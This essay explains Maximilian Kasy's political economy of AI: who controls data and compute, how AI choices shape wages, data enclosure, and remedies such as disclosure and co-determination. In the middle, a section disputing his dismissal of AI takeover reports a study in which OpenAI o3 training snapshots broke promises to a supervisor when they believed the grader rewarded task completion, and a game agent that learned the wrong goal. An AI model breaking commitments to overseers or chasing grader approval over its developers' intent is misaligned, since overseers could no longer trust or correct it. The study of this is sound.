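# Maximilian Kasy on AI, work and who gets the gains

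## Kasy's starting point: people choose what AI is for

Maximilian Kasy is a professor of economics at the University of Oxford who writes about artificial intelligence, inequality and social policy. He argues that AI's effect on jobs and wages depends on who controls the technology and what they use it for.

Kasy studied mathematics and economics in Vienna, then took a master's degree in statistics and a doctorate in economics at Berkeley. He held posts at UCLA and Harvard before Oxford, where he teaches a course on the foundations of machine learning, the branch of AI that finds statistical patterns in data. He also studies inequality and the welfare state, and has worked on field experiments with a basic income in Germany and a job guarantee in Austria. AI brought together these two lines of work, which he had pursued separately for a long time, as he told the Stone Center (2025), a research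 centre on inequality at the City University of New York, in an interview of 4 November 2025.

The phrase "the means of prediction" goes back to a 2021 essay in *Boston Review* by Kasy and Rediet Abebe. A working paper followed in 2023, and Kasy presented it on 1 June at INET Oxford, an economics institute at the university. *The Political Economy of AI* (2024), in the version that the IZA Institute of Labor Economics issued in April 2024, is the most technical statement of the argument. The University of Chicago Press published Kasy's book for general readers, *The Means of Prediction: How AI Really Works (and Who Benefits)*, in October 2025. The 2024 paper became a handbook chapter, *The political economy of AI* (2026), on 24 February 2026. The next day, Economics for Inclusive Prosperity (2026), a network of academic economists, released *Not Inevitable*, a podcast episode in which Kasy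 went over much of the same ground. The network also published two policy briefs by him that month, one on AI (with a January date on its cover) and one on welfare policy. The core argument barely changes from the 2024 paper to the 2026 briefs, though the later pieces have more on language models.

### AI as the pursuit of a number

Kasy defines AI as the construction of systems that maximize a measurable objective, which the field calls the reward. These systems take in data and produce actions. He borrows the definition from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It is broad enough to cover both a chess program that maximizes its chance of winning and a social media feed that maximizes clicks on advertisements. Language models fit a little less obviously. Kasy says their reward combines success at predicting the next word of a text with high ratings from the people who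 grade the model's answers.

Somebody has to pick the number. Kasy thinks this is the question that matters most about any AI system, and hiring software shows why. Let X stand for what an employer knows about an applicant, Y for what she would add to the firm's revenue, and c for her wage. The employer wants a rule h(X), equal to 1 for "hire" and 0 for "reject", that makes this quantity as large as possible:

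E[h(X) · (Y − c)]

E is the average over all applicants, so the formula is the average of what the hired ones bring in, less what they cost. Nobody knows Y in advance, so the software predicts it from the records of past employees and picks every applicant whose predicted Y is at least c.

Suppose an applicant would add €26 an hour at a wage of €20 (the figures are invented). She gets the job. But suppose the employer also has the software predict who will support a union, which Kasy lists among the actual uses of screening software. The software gives her a 50 percent chance of being a supporter, and the employer estimates that a union supporter costs the firm €14 an hour in profit. Her score falls by €7 to €19, which is below the wage, so she is rejected. She is as good at the job as before, and the software has made no error. The employer is better off, but she is worse off, and so perhaps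 are existing staff who wanted a stronger union. If the firm had to agree the objective with its staff, they could remove the union term and she would be hired.

Kasy (2026) argues in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that people mostly discuss the harms of AI as failures to meet an objective, when the dispute is usually over what that objective should be. In another of his examples, a better forecast of who will get cancer can help an insurer turn people away or help a doctor treat them early.

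Kasy therefore thinks the public can debate AI without understanding neural networks. People need to know what the system maximizes, which actions it can choose from and what data it uses. David Autor (2026), a labour economist at MIT who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, agrees. He compares this to voting on right of way at crosswalks, which doesn't require a degree in automotive engineering.

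### The means of prediction

Kasy says that, in practice, whoever controls the inputs used to make AI chooses the reward. He identifies these inputs as data, computing power, expertise and energy, and calls them the "means of prediction", a play on Marx's "means of production".

The reason these inputs are so decisive is partly statistical. A system that learns from data makes errors of two kinds. It can mistake random quirks of its training data for real patterns, which happens less with more data. Or it can be too simple to capture the patterns that are there, and the cure for that is a larger model, which takes more computing power. Researchers at Google DeepMind fitted a formula to this trade-off in 2022, and Kasy reproduces it in the slides for his book, *The Means of Prediction* (2025):

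L(N, D) = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L₀

L is the model's average prediction error, N its size and D the amount of training data. A and B are constants, and L₀ is the error that remains however large N and D are. Because the exponents are small, halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes about twelve times as much data, and halving the part that comes from limited size takes a model nearly eight times as large. Companies that believed in this formula sought to train larger models on more data, and Kasy notes that OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026. Universities and other non-commercial groups could not keep up, so a handful of firms train the largest models and decide what to train them for.

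This account fits large language models better than it fits the hiring example. An employer doesn't need a giant data centre to screen applicants, and Kasy notes in the 2024 paper that simple prediction methods often beat deep neural networks on the smaller data sets typical of labour markets. The employer has control there because it holds the personnel files and has the authority to decide how the firm hires. That may be why Kasy singles out data about individuals as the input that matters most in contested uses of AI.

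Owning an asset also brings in income, but Kasy grants that his book covers control more than income. He compares the way AI firms gathered their data to the enclosure of common land. Some reviewers wanted more on power in general. Autor observes that much of the argument might apply to any concentrated corporate power, a point he thinks Kasy does not fully address. Hauser (2026), in *Oxford-Ökonom*, a review for the German magazine *Surplus*, praises the book's clear method but finds that it does not quite deliver the promised critique of power.

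### The vocabulary of work

Kasy uses a few terms from labour economics to discuss jobs. A firm's average product is its total output divided by its number of workers. The marginal product is the extra output from one more worker. If ten people pack 100 boxes an hour, the average product is ten boxes; if an eleventh person would bring the total to 106, the marginal product is six. In a competitive labour market, the marginal product sets the wage. A new technology can raise the average product while lowering the marginal product, and Kasy's argument about wages starts from that possibility.

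Automation uses technology to do tasks that workers did before, while augmentation uses it to make workers more productive in the tasks they keep. The same AI model can often do either. On the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast, Kasy imagines someone and ten colleagues working out whether AI should automate their jobs or make them more interesting and productive. He would like the people affected by such decisions to make them.

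An outside option is the best alternative a person has if a job or other relationship ends. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), the brief Kasy wrote with the economist Lukas Lehner, explains why it matters even to people who never use it. People who can leave don't have to accept terms worse than their outside option, and in the usual models of bargaining, the side with the better option also gets more of what the relationship produces. Basic income and job guarantees are part of Kasy's thinking about AI for this reason.

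On the technology side, Kasy proposes co-determination, which would give workers a binding say over what data their firm collects and what its software maximizes. He would prefer to do this across a whole industry rather than firm by firm, because a firm's choices also affect workers it does not employ. For AI in general, he told the Stone Center that he would start with a law requiring anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective. Binding decisions about that objective could come later, perhaps from citizens' councils chosen by lot, like those that debated abortion and marriage equality in Ireland.

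### Who is in conflict with whom

Kasy therefore rejects the usual picture of AI risk, in which humanity faces a machine with aims of its own. He complains that those who expect AI to solve every problem and those who expect it to kill everyone both assume that its arrival is inevitable and that past a certain threshold it will improve itself without limit. Both groups also see only conflicts between humans and machines, where he sees conflicts between people. His standard example is a social network whose algorithm maximizes advertising clicks and harms teenagers' mental health in the process. The algorithm does what the company wants, so the conflict is between the company and the teenagers.

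He goes further and denies that AI could take over by itself. When the Stone Center asked whether something like Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, could happen, he said he did not think so, because the technology does not work that way: "it's all about a number that some human picks." He adds that takeover stories serve certain interests by hiding the people in charge. That may well be true, but a story that serves someone's interests can still be correct, so his argument depends on his claim about how the technology works.

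Kasy's 2024 paper is more careful here. He explicitly excludes runaway self-improvement from the discussion and spends several pages on objectives that go wrong. One example is an employment agency whose software maximizes the share of proposed matches that end in a job. If the agency also penalizes people who turn down a match, it may steadily push them into work below their qualifications, so that their skills and wages decline. The software takes no account of outcomes that nobody measured, and Kasy points out that this problem gets worse as the software gets better at its task. He therefore accepts that a system can do damage its owner never intended, but he attributes that damage to a badly chosen objective and assumes that the system does pursue the objective it is given.

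That assumption is open to doubt. Training reinforces behaviour, and the same behaviour can serve different aims. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines a more worrying case, in which a model works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will approve and does that, whatever its developers want. Researchers at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and trained copies of them further on invented documents. They trained some copies to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others to believe the reverse. Each copy then had to promise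 a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a task that was impossible without it. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time if they believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent if they believed that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 percent, which suggests that the o3 training run had strengthened the tendency to do what the grader rewards. The run included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used.

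The result partly fits Kasy's definition, since the late snapshot was optimizing for a score. But OpenAI had the data, computers and experts and set up the training, yet it still got a model whose honesty depended on what it predicted would score well. An owner who controls the inputs controls the reward. How far that control extends to the aims a model acquires in training is an open question, and "some human picks the number" cannot settle it. Kasy's denial of a takeover therefore needs a better argument, though an experiment with broken promises is far from showing that a takeover will happen.

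Much of the rest of Kasy's argument still holds. The hiring software above is a scoring formula that doesn't represent a grader. The employer gets what it asked for, and the applicant loses for the reason Kasy gives. The difficulty arises with models like o3, which learn by trial and error and can reason about how people will judge them. For these models, it also affects Kasy's remedy. Workers who won the right to rewrite such a system's objective would be writing a reward, and would run into the same gap as OpenAI. A disclosure law would tell the public what a firm had trained its system to do, which may differ from what the system learned. On the podcast, Kasy treats research into the inner workings of neural networks as useful mainly to engineers and scientists, and far less important for democratic control than knowing the objective. That ranking looks wrong for these models, because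 people with a vote on the objective would also need tests like those of Højmark and colleagues, and enough access to the model to run them. At present the owners decide who gets that access, and a firm in a hurry to release may accept a risk of unintended behaviour that falls mostly on other people.

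## Why AI can raise output and lower wages

British textile output rose sharply in the early nineteenth century, yet weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds within a few decades, as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recount in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). Kasy thinks AI could similarly lower wages for many more people, or raise them, depending on how firms design and use it.

### A higher curve with a flatter slope

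Kasy sets out the argument with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

Y = y(N₁, …, N_J, K₁, …, K_M, A)

Y is total output. Each N is the number of workers of one type, each K is the amount of one kind of equipment, and A stands for the technology. The marginal product of each type of worker is the slope of this function as their number grows, and under competition it equals their wage. A better technology changes A and usually raises output, but it can make the slope either steeper or flatter. In the slides for his book, Kasy draws output against the number of workers. The curve for the new technology is higher and flatter than the old one, so the firm produces more and each worker earns less.

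A made-up firm with 100 workers shows the mechanism. With its old technology, it produces 20√L units, where L is the number of workers, so one more worker would add about one unit. The firm can replace this technology with either of two others.

| Technology | Formula | Output | Average product | Wage | Wage bill | Left for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20√L | 200 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
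| Automating | 180 + 0.6L | 240 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 60 | 180 |
| Augmenting | 24√L | 240 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 120 | 120 |

The automating technology makes 180 units without any workers, so each worker adds only 0.6 units. The augmenting technology makes every worker a fifth more productive. Total output is the same with both technologies, but under automation 60 units go to the owners that would go to the workers under augmentation.

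This assumes that all 100 people work at any wage, that the new technologies cost the same, that the product's price stays at 1 and that owners keep whatever isn't paid in wages. Kasy adds that wages can differ from marginal products, for instance when few employers compete for workers.

The example also treats the owners as a single party whose choice of technology sets the wage, whereas a small firm among many takes the going wage as given. If every firm automated and the wage fell to 0.6, one of them could switch to the augmenting technology, hire 400 people and make 240 instead of 180. Others would follow and bid the wage up to 0.8, where the two technologies would be equally profitable. Competition would then restore half of what the workers had lost, but they would still earn less than under the old technology. With other numbers, it could restore more or less than half.

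Kasy acknowledges that this framework can explain almost any pattern of wages after the fact, makes no sharp predictions, and isn't specific to AI. Economists used it to attribute rising US inequality to growing demand for graduates. When that pattern broke down around 2000, they turned to the loss of mid-paid office and factory jobs. Kasy's own contribution is to connect A, and with it the slope, to whoever chooses what workplace AI maximizes.

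### Why Kasy wants workers to have a say

If the 100 workers could vote, they would pick the augmenting technology, and the firm would produce as much as before. This is the simplest argument for co-determination. Kasy also uses an example from a 2023 book by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in which strong unions stop firms from cutting wages or dismissing workers. Automation then saves a firm little, and the firm does better by training its workers and making them more productive.

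Bargaining over wages alone can speed up automation, so protection from dismissal matters as well as a fixed wage. Suppose a union fixes the wage at 1 but the firm can still dismiss people. It automates, dismisses everyone and keeps 180. If it can't dismiss anyone either, automation leaves it with 140. The augmenting technology would leave it with 144, provided it could hire 44 more people at that wage.

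Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that managers on bad terms with a union may automate to depend on it less. They also cite evidence that firms aim automation at jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. A firm may even accept lower total output if the owners' share rises enough to leave them with more overall. This strengthens Kasy's case for a say over the technology itself.

The choice is easy in this example because both technologies produce 240. If automation produced 300 instead, vetoing it would waste 60 units. The firm could automate, pay its workers the 120 they would have earned with the augmenting technology, and still have 180 left. Workers could hold out for such a deal only if they had a binding say in the decision.

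### If AI can do most of the work

On the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast, Kasy calls the replacement of all jobs a "fantasy" that suits many people in Silicon Valley, who see themselves as the smart ones and everyone else as unnecessary. He says firms could instead use AI to take the drudgery out of jobs and make people with less training more productive.

One can think well of workers and still expect AI to do most work, because a firm that competes on price uses a machine wherever the machine is cheaper. If AI can do an hour of someone's work for €2, competitive employers won't pay much more than €2 for that hour, whatever they or their staff would prefer. A firm whose workers had voted for augmentation would lose customers to one that had automated. The industry-wide decisions Kasy prefers would deal with domestic rivals but not foreign ones. On this view, augmentation lasts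 only while AI is too weak to do the rest of the job.

AI is improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the pace held, they would reach 160 hours, a working month, some nine months later.

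Models are weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. And completing a task half the time is not enough for an employer who wants it done unsupervised. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool has to be nearly flawless to automate a task, but can help an expert even if it often errs. That argument still holds, though their view in February 2026 that artificial general intelligence was a distant goal looks less convincing after METR's results.

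As with takeover stories, the motives Kasy sees behind talk of full automation don't settle whether AI will be capable of it. His theory allows for such a technology. It would be the extreme case of the flatter slope, where additional work by most people would add almost nothing to output. He could reply that people would still have chosen to build it, but a choice that thousands of firms make under competitive pressure is much harder to change than a choice by one owner. Co-determination works best while there is a productive alternative to automation. Without one, workers would have to rely on a share of the income from AI or on a basic income.

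### If AI makes hard jobs easier

Some economists expect ordinary market forces to narrow wage gaps. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) develop this forecast in detail in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. In their model of the US labour market, each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each task requires certain levels of manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skill. People choose occupations, learn on the job and earn their marginal product. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model on the careers of Americans followed by a national survey since 1979. They then had language models rate how AI could affect each task if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly.

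In the model, AI can automate tasks, augment everyone who does them, or simplify them so that less skilled people can do them well. In experiments, less skilled workers tend to gain more from AI tools, which suggests that simplification does happen.

In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent. Augmentation adds 22 percent and automation adds 8, while simplification subtracts about 3, partly because people learn less from easier work. The 90–10 ratio, which compares wages near the top with those near the bottom, falls by 24 percent, compared with 13 percent if AI progresses slowly and 33 percent if it progresses rapidly. Simplification accounts for this narrowing because it opens well-paid occupations to people who previously lacked the skills for them. Without it, inequality would rise slightly.

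Automation lowers pay in the 100-worker firm but raises it in Althoff and Reichardt's model because it leaves different work for people to do. In the firm, the machines produce their 180 units without human help. In the model, the tasks in an occupation depend on one another, so cheaper machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Althoff and Reichardt assume that AI does an automated task at 73 percent of the cost of human labour. With their values, automating half of an occupation's tasks would raise its wage by about 16 percent if the price of its product stayed the same, while the workers' share of the occupation's revenue would fall from 100 to about 54 percent. This forecast and the expectation that AI will do most work therefore differ in large part over whether AI will leave important tasks that only people can do.

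Less skilled workers have been slower to take up AI, and when Althoff and Reichardt add the costs of adoption, the average pay gain shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent, though the 90–10 wage ratio still falls by 15 percent. Some workers also lose out as the pay gap narrows, because the occupations that grow most are often those whose relative wages fall most, as newcomers compete with the people already there.

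Kasy can accept much of this. He claims that AI could raise or lower wages, and Althoff and Reichardt estimate which it will do. But they take the mix of automation, augmentation and simplification from ratings of what AI can do, so nobody in their model chooses between designs. The model also doesn't address mass unemployment, since each worker picks an occupation every year. It is good evidence that AI could narrow wage gaps without any change in who controls it, but we can't use it to predict whether owners will steer AI towards replacing people.

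### Can anyone steer it?

Acemoglu and colleagues agree with Kasy that people can choose the direction of AI. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable, which is a stricter test than augmentation. In the 100-worker firm, augmentation raises the wage from 1 to 1.2 only because the price of the product does not change. If the extra output pushed the price down by a fifth, the wage would be 0.96, below the original 1.

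They find that only technology that creates new tasks requiring new expertise is unambiguously good for workers. Data science is an example. Hardly anyone used the job title before 2008, but by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Tools that let less expert people do existing expert work help some workers and hurt others. Ride-hailing apps opened taxi driving to almost anyone with a car, and drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the US average between 2000 and 2018. Kasy hopes AI will help less trained workers, but this may also hurt their more experienced colleagues.

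One comparison by Acemoglu and colleagues fits Kasy's argument especially well. A start-up and a social enterprise built an assistant that guides cleaners through their work, answers questions and checks the result. Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers through its Flex app. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two are technically very similar, but the assistant is meant to make cleaners more independent, while Flex appears designed for central control. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

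They think the market supplies too little pro-worker AI because AI firms already know how to sell automation and much of the field's highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities. Their remedies include tax reform, antitrust enforcement and public purchasing in health care and education. Worker voice is one of their nine proposals, but they describe it mainly as workers giving input and rules protecting them, whereas Kasy wants workers to have a binding say.

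The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, also wants technology to make incomes more equal, but he complains, with reason, that the paper left him unsure what pro-worker AI is. The paper calls a search tool for patent examiners pro-worker if it lets them make deeper comparisons, but perhaps labour-saving if it only makes them faster. A regulator would struggle to write that distinction into a rule. Kasy's approach has less of this problem because the people who use the tool would judge it case by case.

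The Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, makes a broader objection. Its *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* argues that policymakers can't know enough to guide a technology. They would have to predict how workers will use it, how much it will raise productivity, where new jobs will appear and which later inventions will build on it. Even the laser's inventor called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964. The largest AI firms also know more than officials do and could shape any rules to keep out competitors.

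The essay's best example is the mechanical telephone switch, which replaced operators in one of the most common jobs for American women. Many operators lost their jobs, were less likely to be working years later, or ended up in lower-paid occupations. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards did not suffer lasting harm, and the switches led to modern digital networks. EIG concludes that governments should support the workers who lose out and not interfere with the technology.

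This is a hard case for Kasy. Co-determination would have avoided part of the knowledge problem, because operators knew their work better than any official did. But they would have had good reason to vote against the switch, and neither telephone users nor future inventors would have had a vote. A right to negotiate the pace of the change and a share of the savings looks easier to defend than a right to block it. EIG's remedy has a different problem, because it depends on governments to compensate workers who have already lost their bargaining power.

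### What has happened to jobs and pay

Workers' share of output has already fallen as output has grown. Between 1981 and 2016, labour's share fell from 74 to 46 percent of value added in US manufacturing, and from 58 to 52 percent of national income. Acemoglu and colleagues link both declines to automation. This only partly fits Kasy's argument, because a worker's share can fall while her pay rises, as in the half-automated occupation above.

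There is also evidence that AI can help people who are at a disadvantage at work. A Chinese delivery platform gave workers with hearing impairments a tool that converts between speech and text, so they could handle customer calls. Their ratings had been lower than other workers', and the tool closed the gap. This result supports Kasy's remark about better uses of AI, but it concerns ratings rather than wages.

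The evidence on young workers in jobs exposed to AI is more worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied US payroll records. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, employment had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such drop. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to automate work rather than augment it, the distinction Kasy's argument relies on.

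The same finding gives some reason to doubt that simplification will help the less skilled, since beginners lost ground to more experienced colleagues. Most of the adjustment was in employment, and pay changed little, so average wages alone would not have shown it. The finding is weak evidence about whether AI will eventually do most work, because the records end in mid-2025, only months after METR's time horizon was about an hour.

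## Who receives the income that AI generates

In the 100-worker firm, automation leaves 180 of 240 units for the owners. A real firm would have to share that income with the company that supplies the AI, and with customers if competition forces prices down. The people whose writing and pictures trained the AI have mostly received nothing. Kasy fears that AI companies will keep a large part of the income because of what they own.

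Kasy explains on the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast that owning an asset usually brings both income and control. A landlord, for example, collects the rent and decides who lives in the flat. But it's possible to have only one of the two, like a shareholder who receives dividends but can't vote, or a planning office that has a say over property but collects no rent. AI companies have both. In Kasy's account, they scrape the internet, sell the results back to the public and choose what their models maximize.

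### The comparison with enclosure

English villagers once had rights to use common land, such as for grazing animals. Over several centuries, landowners turned much of it into private property. This created a large class of landless farm workers who depended on wages, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). These families lost income, and without common land on which to keep a cow, they also found it harder to turn down a bad job. Marx called this process "primitive accumulation", meaning acquiring capital outside the market.

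Kasy told the Stone Center that AI companies are enclosing data much as landowners once enclosed common land. They trained their models on essentially the entire internet, including Wikipedia, academic papers and newspapers. Some of this material was never held in common, since *The New York Times*, for example, owns its articles. But the companies still turned other people's work into models that the companies own.

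Autor thinks the comparison with enclosure is central to the book. He asks why AI needs a political economy when breakfast cereal doesn't, given that customers can refuse to buy either. He answers that AI companies reallocated property rights on their own, which goes beyond a normal market transaction. He adds that enclosure made farming more productive but distributed the gains badly and with almost no democratic process.

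Autor also considers the objection that anyone can still use the data. He calls this nominally true but practically meaningless if the models displace the illustrators, translators and reporters who made the material. That reply is only partly convincing, because a translator can still use and sell her old translations, unlike the villager whose cow was fenced out. She loses customers, as the weavers did. Her stronger complaint is that, unlike the weavers, she also supplied the material for the machine and nobody paid her for it.

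Shahshahani (2026) offers a better reply, arguing that scraping weakens people's incentive to create. The existing data remain, but people may stop adding to them, and AI performance eventually suffers too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, now has paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* acknowledges that these deals can be seen as cost recovery but treats them as uncomfortably close to enclosure. The deals do return some income to the people who maintain the commons, though a price that Microsoft can easily afford could shut out a smaller user.

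### Why one person's refusal changes so little

Kasy thinks rights over their own data cannot give people control over what AI does, because models learn patterns across people. The European Union's privacy law, in effect since 2018, grants such rights by letting people withhold their data, have it deleted or trade it for services.

Suppose a health insurer offers a million customers €10 each for their medical records. It wants to learn which publicly visible traits predict a disease, then charge people with those traits €500 more. A customer with the traits ends up €490 worse off if she sells her record and €500 worse off if she refuses, because the insurer can still learn the pattern from everyone else's records. So she sells, as does everyone in her position. Healthier customers may pay less, so customers' interests conflict with each other's as well as with the insurer's.

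Better privacy technology does not help her. The standard in computer science is differential privacy, which requires that

P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ S)

X and X′ are the database with and without her record, in either order. M is a procedure that produces a report with random noise, and S is any set of possible reports. If ε is 0.1, including her record can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. The insurer therefore learns almost nothing from her record, but it still learns the pattern and applies it to her.

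Economists call this a data externality. Kasy compares it to climate change, where one person's flight hardly affects her own risk of disaster but everyone's flights together raise it. For the same reason, a market in data would probably pay individuals very little. Data have a high average product, but their marginal product is tiny because a model works almost as well without any one person's contribution. A large group can bargain for more, as Wikimedia has, and Shahshahani proposes a data market with an intermediary. Kasy wants groups to decide whether companies may collect and use the data at all, and at what price.

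Many people also can't realistically refuse, because they need to be on the same platform as their friends or customers. Kasy calls these platforms "artificial natural monopolies". People can phone a friend who uses another phone company, and social networks could technically connect in the same way, but the platforms deliberately prevent it. Once a platform has enough users, it can demand more data from them.

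### How scale leads to market power

The DeepMind formula in Kasy's brief on the production function of AI has diminishing returns, which would normally help small competitors. A rival with a tenth of the leader's data and a model a tenth of the size would have 1.9 times the leader's error from limited data and 2.2 times the error from limited model size. But if the number of training steps grows in proportion to the data, the rival needs only about a hundredth of the leader's computing power.

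The leader therefore spends a hundred times as much to roughly halve the avoidable error. That makes sense only if enough customers will pay for the better model. AI companies bet that customers would, and Kasy concludes that clever algorithms alone could not win the race. Few companies can afford to compete. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

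According to the same page, annual revenue per employee is roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. Revenue is not profit, but few employees share whatever profit there is. In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, a review of Kasy's book, Tao (2026) notes that technical experts can bargain for part of that profit because their practical experience is hard to replace. The people who grade models' answers have much less bargaining power. Kasy describes low-wage workers in Venezuela and Kenya who spend their days reading descriptions of violence and abuse.

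Autor's question about whether the argument is specific to AI is strongest here, because aircraft manufacturing also has large up-front costs and few suppliers. The enclosure of data is more distinctive, but it does not apply to an employer that trains hiring software on its own personnel files.

### What Kasy would change

Kasy wants to build control over AI wherever it affects people. A school board could decide what its teaching software is for, a town could set rules for predictive policing, and a social network's users could decide how it selects the posts in their feeds. He prefers this to nationalizing OpenAI or X, which would give control to whoever runs the government at the moment.

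Kasy's first step is disclosure of objectives, which would work much like the financial accounts that companies already publish. Citizens' councils with binding powers would go further than the Irish precedent, in which 100 people heard all sides for a year but only made a recommendation.

Kasy does not expect companies to accept this out of goodwill. An engineer may care about hate speech, but her employer has to sell advertisements. He looks instead to people who can make harmful uses less profitable, such as workers who strike, consumers who leave, journalists, courts and legislators. These remedies differ in whether they shift control, income or both.

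| Remedy | Control | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of objectives | Informs the public but gives it no vote | No direct effect |
| Binding citizens' councils | Moves to the people affected | Moves only if the new objective changes prices, pay or profits |
| Co-determination | Moves partly to workers | Can raise wages |
| Connections between platforms | Users can leave more easily | Reduces what platforms can extract |
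| Strikes, boycotts and lawsuits | Give temporary leverage | Depends on the settlement |
| Taxes on AI profits or data | Stays with the owners | Moves to the public |

Disclosure and citizens' councils mainly shift control over AI. A council that stopped the insurer from pricing by predicted disease would also redistribute income, but one that made a chatbot more honest might leave its owner's profits untouched. These proposals fit the enclosure comparison poorly, because the villagers lost their livelihoods as well as their control. *AI automation is enclosure* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Following Thomas Paine, who wrote about land enclosures, it proposes a data tax to fund a basic income, which would redistribute income but leave the companies in charge.

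Autor expects some readers to scoff at Kasy's faith in democracy, given its current state, but he notes that Kasy means much more than elections. Tao worries that persuasive AI-generated text and fake media could distort public debate before any council meets.

### Do falling prices pass the gains on?

If competition is strong enough, owning a model may not be very profitable. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fell fastest at first, by 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. They suggest that companies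 can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down.

Models that anyone can download add to this pressure. The best ones that run on a home computer are a year or less behind the most advanced models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. This weakens Kasy's argument about control as well as income, because people can run and adapt such a model themselves.

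Test scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work. The economist Nils Lehr also pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that prices may be low partly because investors cover AI companies' losses.

AI Frontiers explains how cheap machines can help workers. Farming employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2 percent today, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Farm machines made food cheap, so spending moved to things that still needed people, and the makers of the machines did not come to dominate the economy. Corn now costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4, and much of the difference pays for transport, processing and retail work. If AI makes some tasks extremely cheap, workers who do the remaining tasks could likewise receive a larger share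 of income.

AI Frontiers qualifies this. Machines that are only slightly better than people can take jobs without lowering prices much. Rapid change can ruin people who have no other work available. Riots broke out in England in 1830 after threshing machines took away farm labourers' winter work, but areas with more alternative jobs saw few or none. If machines did all the work, their owners would receive nearly all the income.

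Whether AI is more like farm machinery or enclosed land depends largely on whether competitors can reproduce what earns the money, as they can with a harvester but not with a village common. Epoch's price data suggest that competitors can soon reproduce a model of a given quality. The newest model and the computing power to train its successor are harder to reproduce. Low prices also don't determine who has control. Internet search is free to use, but the search company still decides how to rank the results.

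An AI company's valuation is evidence of the profits investors expect, which may never arrive. A company valued at $1 trillion, for example, would need annual profits of $50 billion to earn its investors 5 percent a year on that sum. For now, a lot of the income from AI goes to the companies' suppliers, including those that provide computing power. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

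### Narrower wages, wider wealth

AI could shift income towards owners even if no AI company had market power. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) studied this in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, using a survey of 28,588 British employees and a model of the UK economy. About 60 percent of workers near the top of the income distribution had jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 percent near the bottom. But high earners also owned the most wealth and held more of it in assets such as shares.

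In the model, technology increases the share of tasks that capital can do. Rockall and colleagues first assumed that AI would raise capital's share of income by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as earlier automation had between 1980 and 2014. They then let firms choose how much AI to adopt. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 100, when one person has everything.

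| Scenario | Wage Gini (points) | Wealth Gini (points) | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI on the same scale | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI that also complements some workers | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI when firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

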